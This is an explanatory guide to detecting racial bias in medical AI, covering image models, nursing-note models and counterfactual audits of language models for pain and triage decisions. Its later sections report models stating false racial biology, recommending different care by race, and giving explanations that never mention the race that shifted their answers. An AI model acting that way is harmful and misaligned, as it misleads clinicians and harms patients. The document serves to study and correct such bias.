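A lung test for a job such as firefighting should show whether people can breathe in enough air to do the work, rather than how they compare with the average person. Rossiter and Weill's 1974 study found no racial difference in the breathing capacity that workers needed to reach a given level of exercise, which suggests using the same standard for everyone. An exercise test would be better still, since Khazanchi and colleagues cite early research in which exercise capacity estimated from FEV1 differed from measured capacity by as much as 150 percent.

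Compensation depends mainly on how much lung function the job destroyed, and the most useful comparison is the worker's own earlier result. If the six-foot man blew out 4.1 litres when he was hired at 25, he has lost 0.6 litres by age 40, some of it through normal ageing. That loss can be calculated without knowing his race, although a baseline taken at 25 cannot show what he had already lost as a child.

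## Test whether a model has learned race without being given it

Other columns in a dataset carry some of the same information as race, so a model can still learn race after the race column is deleted. In Bundy and colleagues' survey, 49.7 percent of Black adults and 28.3 percent of White adults had no private insurance. If a clinic saw equal numbers of both, the probability that a patient without private insurance was Black would be 49.7 / (49.7 + 28.3), or 64 percent. In a segregated city, the patient's postcode would make race much easier to predict. Patterns of care also differ by race. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, found differences in spending between equally ill Black and White patients. A flexible model can combine dozens of these clues to infer race, even if nobody intended it to.

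### Race in medical images

Radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict self-reported race from medical images alone. They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. As controls, they also tried to predict race from other facts about the patients, without the images.

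| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, tested within the same dataset | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, tested at other hospitals | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans, tested at other hospitals | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of the controls predicted race nearly as well as the chest X-rays did. The networks still recognised race after the researchers dimmed the brightest areas, such as bone, and after they filtered the images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares. A network trained on a single square from the top row reached 0.87 or 0.88. The researchers never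 identified the feature that allowed the networks to recognise race.

When the researchers trained a network on data in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may therefore help the network identify race more than the other controls suggest, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images for training.

Race is much harder to recognise in heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), a network trained at Stanford reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74 on patients there and 0.63 to 0.71 at a Los Angeles hospital. The team then varied the shares of men among White patients and among all other patients in the training data. When the shares were equal, the AUC for telling White patients from others was 0.57. It rose to about 0.85 as the data approached the extreme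 in which every White patient was a man and everyone else was a woman, because the network could recognise sex and use it to guess race.

Sex and age probably do not explain the X-ray results, since Gichoya and colleagues found that race was about as easy to recognise within each sex and age group. But other differences between racial groups could explain them, including illnesses that have social causes.

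### Race in nursing notes

For *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at a Boston hospital and a New York hospital, and deleted words such as "Black", "Caucasian" and "Creole". Models trained on the remaining text predicted race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

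The researchers also showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 doctors, who identified the patient's race correctly 54 percent of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the models usually had all of a patient's notes while the doctors saw one, and because the researchers deliberately included as many notes that the model got wrong as notes it got right. Still, a doctor who reviews a model's advice is unlikely to notice when the advice depends on race.

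Among the most predictive words, "sickle" and "hypertension" pointed to Black patients because those conditions are more common among them. "Kosher" and "Russian" pointed to White patients. So did "reddened", "pale" and "bruising", perhaps because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. Among married women, notes mentioned a husband for 64 percent of White patients and 50 percent of Black patients. The phrase "very demanding" was rare but more common in notes about Black patients. Some of the racial signal therefore comes from the staff rather than the patient's body.

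Adam and colleagues then simulated the harm this could do. They took real notes and invented a treatment that half the patients needed but that doctors gave less often to Black patients. A model trained on the notes without being given race still learned part of the bias. A racial gap of 10 percentage points in the doctors' decisions produced a gap of 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a gap of 30 points produced one of nearly 10.

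### Look for race inside the model

A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and its last layer converts those numbers into a prediction. A developer can test whether the network has learned race by freezing the other layers and training a new last layer to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a network trained only to detect disease in X-rays, and got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that such models probably use race in their decisions.

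A network whose internal numbers can be used to predict race does not necessarily use race in its own predictions, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. For example, a network trained to sort coloured shapes by colour may also record shape in its internal numbers. A new last layer could then recover the shape, even though the original last layer ignores it. Glocker and colleagues ran the race test on four networks, using chest X-rays from Stanford.

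| How the network was trained | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| To detect disease, on all patients | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| To detect disease, on White patients only | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| To recognise objects in everyday photographs | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| No training (random settings) | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The network trained on photographs was never trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to diagnose disease by race, yet race was as easy to recover from it as from the disease networks. A high AUC therefore shows that the images contain information about race, but not that a model uses it to predict disease. A low AUC is more informative, because a model can hardly use information that its internal numbers do not contain. A developer who runs this test should include the untrained network and the photograph network for comparison.

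The network learns whatever distinguishes the groups in its data, which could be inherited body build, years of untreated illness, how technicians took the image or which words nurses chose. Recovering race, or showing that a prediction uses it, is therefore not evidence of a biological cause.

### Change the signal and compare the errors

A better test is to change how much racial information the model holds and see whether its errors change. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues add a second output that predicts race. During training, they reward or penalise the network for holding racial information, and they train five networks at each of 25 strengths of reward or penalty. If the networks with more racial information also have larger racial gaps in accuracy, that information is probably contributing to the gaps.

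The team first checked the method on a case with a known answer. They altered a set of X-rays so that age was strongly associated with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Across the networks, the correlation between age information and unfairness was 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation.

They then tested race in a model that detects an enlarged heart. The correlation was 0.47, and some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. The result was different for an acne model, which held a lot of information about age and was much less likely to detect acne in older patients. Changing the amount of age information did not reliably change that gap, so the developers would have to look for another cause.

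Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 networks on Boston chest X-rays and found a correlation of 0.71 between how much racial information a network encoded and its racial gap in missed pleural effusions. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the racial information contributes to the gap, because penalizing a network for encoding race may also remove other information that affects accuracy.

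### Compare errors within social strata

A model can make more errors for one racial group without using race at all. In the earlier invented example, 80 of the 110 ill people in group A are poor, compared with 20 of the 65 in group B. Suppose a model misses 30 percent of ill people who are poor and 10 percent of other ill people, whatever their race:

Group A: 80 × 30% + 30 × 10% = 27 missed cases, or 25 percent of 110

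Group B: 20 × 30% + 45 × 10% = 10.5 missed cases, or 16 percent of 65

The racial gap disappears when we compare poor people with other poor people. If a gap remained, the model might be using race, or the people we compare might differ socially in some other way.

Real comparisons of this kind are less complete. *CheXclusion* (2020) found, in separate comparisons, that X-ray models detected disease least well in Hispanic patients and in patients on Medicaid. *Looking Beyond What You See* (Moukheiber, Mahindre and colleagues, 2023) sorted about 194,000 X-rays into eight groups by race, local income and insurance. The average gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups was 42 percentage points. Retraining the model's last layer on balanced data, with a penalty for unequal errors, reduced the gap to 32 points.

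These figures compare the extremes of eight groups, so they do not show whether race mattered among people with the same income and insurance. The study also combined everyone who was not White. A developer should instead report results for specific racial groups with the same income and insurance, such as Black and White patients with low incomes and public insurance.

Age and disease rates need the same treatment. Black patients in the Stanford data were several years younger than White patients and had fewer pleural effusions. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to match the groups on age and disease rates, the racial gap in how often the model wrongly declared patients healthy disappeared. The model was still worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. Inaccurate labels, which resampling cannot correct, could be one reason.

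The same stratum can also mean different things for different groups. In *Fair Machine Learning for Healthcare Requires Recognizing the Intersectionality of Sociodemographic Factors*, Valentine, Charney and Landi (2024) studied about 2.5 million patients in a New York health system and measured income by postcode. Among White patients, those in richer postcodes were less likely to have a schizophrenia diagnosis, but among Black patients, they were more likely to have one. Postcode averages hide differences in income between residents, and a diagnosis also depends partly on the doctor.

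### Move the model to another site

A model that relies on a local link between race and poverty may fail where that link is different. Radiology models often do worse at hospitals they were not trained on, for many reasons. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports losses of up to 24 percent in specificity, the share of healthy people a model correctly identifies as healthy.

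Yang and colleagues tested whether fairness holds after such a move. At the Boston hospital, standard correction methods closed gaps in how often the networks missed disease, with little loss of overall accuracy. The team then ran the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam, and examined 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

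Choosing the network with the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. This is useful because a developer can measure that information before using the model at another hospital. But only the Californian dataset recorded race, so most of the evidence about transfer concerns age and sex. The final version appeared in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

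Yang and colleagues also give a formula that locates the source of a new gap:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + increase in errors for group 1 − increase in errors for group 2

One network trained at Stanford was almost equally likely to miss illness in women and men there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it wrongly declared healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

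The researchers suggest that race may be related to disease through socioeconomic status, in ways that vary by place and time. They did not measure poverty at any site, so they could not test this. A stronger study would choose two hospitals where the poverty rates of Black and White patients differ by known amounts, and check whether the model's racial errors change with the size of that difference.

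### How feature-importance scores mislead

Developers often try to find out more quickly whether a model has learned race by using feature-importance scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs. These scores are unreliable when inputs are correlated. Suppose a town has equal numbers of people from groups A and B, with all of group A living in the north and all of group B in the south. Poverty, which is not in the data, makes the risk of a disease 11 percent in the north and 6.5 percent in the south. The average risk is 8.75 percent, so the scores for a northern resident must add up to the 2.25 percentage points above that average.

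Three models that all start from 6.5 percent fit the town equally well.

| What the model adds | Credit to postcode | Credit to race | Prediction for a member of group A who moves south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points for living in the north | 2.25 | 0 | 6.5% |
| 4.5 points for being in group A | 0 | 2.25 | 11% |
| 2.25 points for each | 1.125 | 1.125 | 8.75% |

Training on the same data could produce any of these models, so a developer could report that race matters a great deal or not at all. The models' predictions differ only for people who don't fit the local pattern, which is another reason to test at a second site.

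Some scoring methods rate an input by how well it predicts the model's output when the other inputs are unknown. Because everyone in group A lives in the north, these methods would give race half the credit even in the first model, which doesn't use race. If the developer deletes the race column, postcode will get all the credit, but no prediction for the town's present residents will change. Poverty, the only cause of the difference, never gets a score because it has no column.

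Real groups overlap more than this, so the data usually limit the possible answers, but each input's credit still depends on which inputs and method the developer chose. *From Signals to Causes* (Das and Tan, 2026) makes the general point that such scores indicate which inputs influence a prediction but not why, and that they are sensitive to confounders. A high score for race therefore describes how the model uses its inputs, not the patient's biology.

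### Altered images and a panel from several disciplines

For images, the usual equivalent is a heatmap of the areas that most affected the prediction. A heatmap might highlight the collarbone without showing whether its position, brightness or shape mattered. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a method that Google researchers developed to answer that question:

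1. They train a classifier, for example to predict race from chest X-rays.
2. They train a second network to generate realistic images that preserve whatever the classifier responds to.
3. They search for single visual features that change the classifier's answer, and generate versions of an image with more or less of each.
4. They show these versions to a panel that includes clinicians, social scientists and engineers, who propose explanations.

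One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of eyes. Adding thicker eyeliner to a photograph made the classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin. The panel's explanation was that low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner.

The classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black if the bones stood out more, the upper lungs looked smaller or the collarbones sat lower. The panel considered whether differences in bone density could come from living conditions that the data did not record. It suggested that the smaller appearance of the upper lungs might reflect differences in lung disease or in screening for it.

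The collarbone feature probably had more to do with how staff took the X-rays. Collarbones look higher in images from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients who cannot leave their beds. The panel expected more of these images among Black patients, who are admitted more often, but the classifier associated high collarbones with patients who were not Black. White patients may have been over-represented among the portable images in this dataset.

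The researchers did not test these explanations. The panel also went too far in saying that there are no known racial differences in lung volume, since the spirometry studies described earlier measured them. The bone feature cannot be the whole signal, since Gichoya and colleagues' networks recognised race almost as well without the brightest parts of the image. Researchers can still use the method to find specific things to check. For instance, they could repeat the analysis without the portable X-rays and see whether the collarbone feature disappears.

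### When removing racial information does harm

Removing racial information can make a model less accurate for the people the removal was meant to protect. Dropping the race input did this in the example with the unreliable poverty flag, and suppressing the same information inside a neural network could do it too. Brown and colleagues add that some conditions vary with a patient's characteristics. Keloid scars, for example, are more common in darker skin, and a skin model that could not take this into account might diagnose them less well.

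The experiments confirm that making a model fairer by one measure can make it worse by another. Moukheiber and colleagues' correction lowered average accuracy from 64 to 60 percent. Among Yang and colleagues' networks for identifying healthy X-rays, those with smaller racial gaps in error rates tended to have larger racial gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.64). This is the conflict between fairness criteria described earlier.

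A model can be made fairer without becoming less accurate, as Brown and colleagues' heart models show. The accuracy a model gains from race may also be temporary. If race improves predictions at one hospital because it stands in for poverty, it may worsen them at a hospital where race and poverty are less closely linked. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can remove information about race from images at all. They recommend checking results by race and designing models to equalise outcomes.

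The replies do not justify removing racial information by default. Developers can compare versions of the model that hold more and less of it, as recommended earlier for models with and without a race input. If a version with less racial information is as accurate for every group, it is the better choice because it is less likely to depend on local conditions. Otherwise, the developer should first try to measure what race was standing in for.

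## Audit language models for racial assumptions about disease

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next word in large collections of text. Hospitals are building them into tools for writing notes, sorting emergency patients by urgency and supporting decisions, as Young and Matthews (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* These models have no race coefficient to inspect, so the usual test is a counterfactual audit, which changes only the patient's stated or implied identity in a case and compares the model's answers.

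### How text passes on the error

Some of the text that language models train on is out of date. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) points out that models learn from websites and textbooks without assessing the quality of the research. If the old kidney equation, with its race multiplier, appears on ten pages for every page that gives the new one, a model that reproduces the most common wording will give the old equation.

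True statistics can also mislead. Black Americans do have more strokes, but many texts report this without the causes. A model trained on those texts links the word "Black" to strokes, much as the race-only model in the poverty example learned a risk ratio of 1.7.

Other texts repeat false beliefs that even some people with medical training hold. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) asked 222 White medical students and junior doctors to rate 15 supposed biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false item as possibly, probably or definitely true. A single "possibly" was enough to be counted in that half, and the average participant accepted only 12 percent of the false items. Still, 40 percent of first-year students and 25 percent of the junior doctors accepted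 that Black people have thicker skin.

Participants who accepted more false items rated a Black patient's pain about half a point lower than a White patient's on a ten-point scale, and their treatment recommendations were less accurate. Those who accepted fewer rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher. The list itself turns a disease rate into a claim about biology by counting White people's lower risk of stroke as a true biological difference. But in the survey described earlier, social factors accounted for most of the racial gap in cardiovascular deaths.

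Developers usually add a later stage of training in which people grade the model's answers. Omiye and colleagues suggest that this may correct answers to well-known sensitive questions. But a model could learn to avoid an offensive sentence and keep the association behind it, so an audit should look for three separate failures:

- stating a false biological claim, such as a racial difference in skin thickness;
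- giving race too much weight in a diagnosis;
- recommending different care for patients who are identical except for race.

### False biological claims

Between May and August 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. All four models described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist. GPT-4 answered the question about pain thresholds correctly every time, but Claude sometimes claimed that Black people have more of a certain pain receptor. Answers about kidney function mentioned race whether or not the question did, while answers about lung capacity mentioned it only when the question did.

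The researchers also objected to GPT-4's claim that normal lung function is 10 to 15 percent lower in Black people. Studies have measured a gap of roughly that size, but GPT-4 was wrong to treat the lower average as normal. An audit therefore needs an answer key that separates baseless claims, such as the one about skin, from measured differences that a model explains or applies badly. Otherwise developers may train models to deny differences that exist.

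Even experts may not agree on what counts as bias. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* describes a test that put the same nine questions to two of Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 correctly rejected false premises about lung capacity and brain size, though some of the earlier problems remained. At most three of the five raters reported bias in any one answer.

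All these models are now old, and their results say little about current ones. The nine questions are still a cheap first test.

### Too much weight on race in a diagnosis

A real difference in disease rates justifies only a limited change in a diagnosis. Suppose a disease is three times as common in group A as in group B, and a patient from group B has a 1 percent chance of having it. A patient from group A with the same symptoms then has a chance of about 3 percent. A model that moves the disease from the bottom of its list to the top has given race too much weight. If the disease is more common in group A only because of poverty, and the notes show that this patient is well off, even 3 percent is too high.

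Zack and colleagues (2024) devised two tests for this problem and found that GPT-4 produced stereotyped patients. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, repeated the tests on GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test, they asked each model to invent 100 patients with each of ten diseases. For all ten diseases, the racial mix of every model's invented patients differed from that of real American patients.

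The researchers then asked each model for a ranked list of diagnoses in ten real emergency cases, changing only the patient's race. Statistically significant differences appeared in eight cases for Grok 3, four for Llama 3.3, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3. Both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 had failed the earlier test with invented patients.

The patients a language model invents are weak evidence of how it diagnoses. If 60 percent of people with a disease are Black, a model that always describes the most typical patient will make all 100 of 100 invented patients Black, even if it would correctly estimate the share at 60 percent when asked. The exaggeration matters more when teachers use such cases, because students may learn that the disease hardly occurs in people who aren't Black.

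A model can also add false facts to a real case. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* describes reports that GPT-3.5 wrote about 200 patients. Sixteen showed bias in how the model restated the patient's history, and 21 had significant racial disparities in diagnosis. In one example, the model added a safari trip in South Africa to Black men's histories, which could lead a doctor to look for tropical infections.

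GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. These predictions may be accurate, since Obermeyer and colleagues found that White patients cost more than equally ill Black patients. But they would be harmful if a hospital used them to measure how much care patients need.

### Different care for the same patient

UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* summarises an audit that Omar and colleagues published in 2025. They gave 1,000 emergency cases to nine models, including GPT-4o, and varied the patient's race, gender, sexuality, income and housing, which produced more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQ. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes.

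Results for pain have changed as models have developed. Young and Matthews cite Logé and colleagues, who found racial differences in the treatment that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended, and Cameron Young and colleagues, who found none with GPT-4 and Gemini. Young and Matthews' own audit, from November 2026, covers 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as extended reasoning turned on. The models include GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

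Each case came in eight versions, for men and women of four races, and the researchers compared results for the other seven versions with those for the White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In 50 cases written by a clinician, the data ruled out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

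The results for opioids are less certain. In the same 50 cases, the audit could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. Offering it was correct in every case, so the cases could not show whether models withhold opioids fairly when withholding is correct.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. Llama 3.2 recommended the high dose for the White man in 93 percent of its answers, while Gemma 3 did so in 6 percent. A second copy of Gemma 3, running on another company's system at higher numerical precision, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often.

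Race did affect the models' answers in *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026). The models rated 120 real emergency cases on the standard five-level scale of urgency. Five copies of a model first rated each case separately, then read some or all of one another's answers over two rounds. A final step combined their answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models, each with four patterns of communication between the copies. The table compares the results for the Black and White versions of each case.

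| Model | Separate answers that changed with race | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Average gap in team decisions, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma 27B | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025 to 0.042 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039 to 0.061 |

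In all 20 combinations of model and communication pattern, the team treated the Black version as more urgent on average. A gap of 0.05 means about one patient in 20 moved up a level. Wang and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, and repeated answers to the same case are not independent. But random variation should push as many answers one way as the other, and all 20 averages lean the same way.

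The extra urgency did not make the decisions less accurate for Black patients. The models tended to underestimate urgency, so in four of the five the error was slightly smaller for the Black version. The harm is to an equally sick White patient, who waits longer. A reader could not have found the problem in the models' reasoning. When the team reran two of the models, none of the 1,983 written explanations for decisions that differed by race mentioned race.

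### Why the 2026 audits seem to disagree

Young and Matthews detected no disadvantage to minority patients, while Wang and colleagues found a racial gap in every team. These results are closer than they sound, because Young and Matthews would also have reported a consistent racial difference if they had only counted the direction of each difference, as Wang and colleagues did. In Young and Matthews's study, when the cases stated race, Black patients received higher average pain ratings than White patients in 15 of the 17 configurations that answered the 50 clinician-written cases. Six differences remained significant after a weaker correction, applied within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

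The size of the difference is more useful than the audit's verdict. The median gap in pain ratings was 0.03 points out of 10, too small for a patient to notice. But moving one patient in 20 to a different level of urgency could matter in a crowded emergency department.

An audit's result also depends on the task. In Jarrett and colleagues' audit of emergency triage, which Young and Matthews cite, a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

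The cue used to signal a patient's race also affects the result. The pain gap favoured Black patients in 15 of the 17 configurations when cases used racial labels, and in 12 when names replaced the labels. Young and Matthews suggest that training may teach models to respond carefully when a case states a patient's race, though they did not test this. They also cite Tonneau and colleagues, who found in 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped.

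These findings may not hold for models that the researchers did not test. Several of the commercial models in the pain audit are small, cheap versions, and hospitals may be using larger or newer ones.

### How to run an audit

1. **Write at least 50 paired cases.** Change only the identity, and include a version that does not mention race. Repeating a few cases many times is no substitute. With six cases, the smallest *p*-value that Young and Matthews' test could produce was 2/64, or 0.031, while a standard correction for seven comparisons requires 0.05/7, or 0.007. Leave out anything the model can copy. In a pilot that stated the patient's own pain rating, the models simply repeated it in 61 to 100 percent of answers.

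2. **Use labels and several names per group.** Gemma 3 at first seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. Most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. With the other, Todd Walsh, it almost disappeared.

3. **Run each prompt several times.** Models often change their answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. An auditor can subtract this random variation:

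   excess change = share of answers that change with identity − share that change on a repeat

When the prompt stated race, Gemma 3 changed its opioid decision in 19 percent of comparisons between the White man and another identity, compared with 18 percent of repeats of the same prompt.

4. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** If identity had no effect, 1,386 tests could still produce up to about 69 results below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The report should also give the largest difference that the data cannot rule out.

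5. **Vary social circumstances separately from race.** Names also suggest class, age and region, so a model may respond to the poverty it associates with a name. The invented results below show how to detect this.

| Patient's name | High income stated | Low income stated | Income not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of White Americans | 60% offered a scan | 40% | 56% |
| Typical of Black Americans | 60% offered a scan | 40% | 46% |

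The gap appears only when the case omits income, which suggests that the model is inferring income from the name. If the gap remained when income was stated, the model would be responding to race or to something else the name implies. In the table, poorer patients also get fewer scans whatever their race, which is a second problem.

6. **Test the complete system that the clinic will use.** The two copies of Gemma show that an audit of a model may not hold after a change of settings or provider. A team of models also needs its own audit.

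### When equal answers are wrong

A model can treat all patients equally and still perform badly. In each of the first six cases of the pain audit, Llama 3.2 gave the same pain rating whoever the patient was. These ratings count as perfectly equal, but they are weak evidence of fairness because the model hardly responded to anything.

Sometimes a real difference in risk should change the answer. For example, if a patient with unexplained kidney disease is Black, a model may reasonably suggest testing sooner for the APOL1 variants described earlier, but it should not assume that the patient has them. Social circumstances can also change the answer, since a patient without insurance may need a cheaper drug.

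Clinicians should therefore sort the cases before the audit begins. Every version of a broken-leg case should get the same answer. Where there is good evidence of a difference in risk, clinicians should write down how the answer ought to change and score each version against its own correct answer. This also catches a model that ignores a real difference and would pass a simple test for equality.

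### Race-related features inside a model

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to find and suppress racial associations inside two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break the numbers a model computes as it processes text into thousands of separate features. They then looked for features that predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black or a White patient.

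The most predictive feature in each model responded to "African American", as expected, but also to words about cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. The researchers then artificially strengthened this feature while the model judged whether patients might become belligerent. "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered "yes" answers by 1 point in the smaller model and raised them by 9 in the larger one. No explanation from either model mentioned race.

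This is good evidence that the association can affect answers. The size of the effect is less informative, because the researchers used a score that rewarded "yes" answers to choose how much to strengthen the feature. Mentioning a patient's race would probably have a much smaller effect.

Next, they suppressed the feature while the models invented patients, and compared the results with those from telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

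| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share of Black patients as better. That is reasonable when the share starts at 99 percent, but fibroids are more common in Black women, so the right target is the actual share of fibroid patients who are Black.

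In more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, even suppressing several race-related features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3 percent. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial gap in four of five tasks, but overcorrected in the one about cocaine. The researchers suggest that in realistic cases, information about race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts, so suppressing all of it could remove knowledge that the model needs.

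### Instructions, retrieval and removing race

Telling a model to be fair is the easiest remedy, but its results are inconsistent. In Omar and colleagues' audit, according to UCSF, instructions reduced bias in 67 percent of cases for GPT-4o. In Wang and colleagues' teams, a fairness instruction at the final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels and did not always narrow it. Instructing every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. A developer who adds such an instruction should then repeat the audit.

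Xing and Gouliev gave DeepSeek V3 web search and a database of cases with experts' diagnoses. This reduced the average racial difference in the ranking of diagnoses from 0.26 places to about 0.16. DeepSeek V3 had shown no significant differences without the database, so there was little to correct. The database held the same kind of material as the test, so the system may have improved by finding similar answers.

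Removing race from the case works better if done early enough. When Wang and colleagues removed it only at the final step, the gap remained because the copies' earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. Removing it for every copy eliminated the gap by design and left accuracy almost unchanged. Adam and colleagues found that, in practice, other details in a patient's notes can still reveal race. Removing race also discards information in the few cases where it should affect the answer.

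A clinic could run each case twice, changing only the stated race, and send the case to a doctor if the answers differ. With the models Wang and colleagues tested, roughly 6 to 11 percent of cases would go to a doctor, some only because of random variation in the answers.
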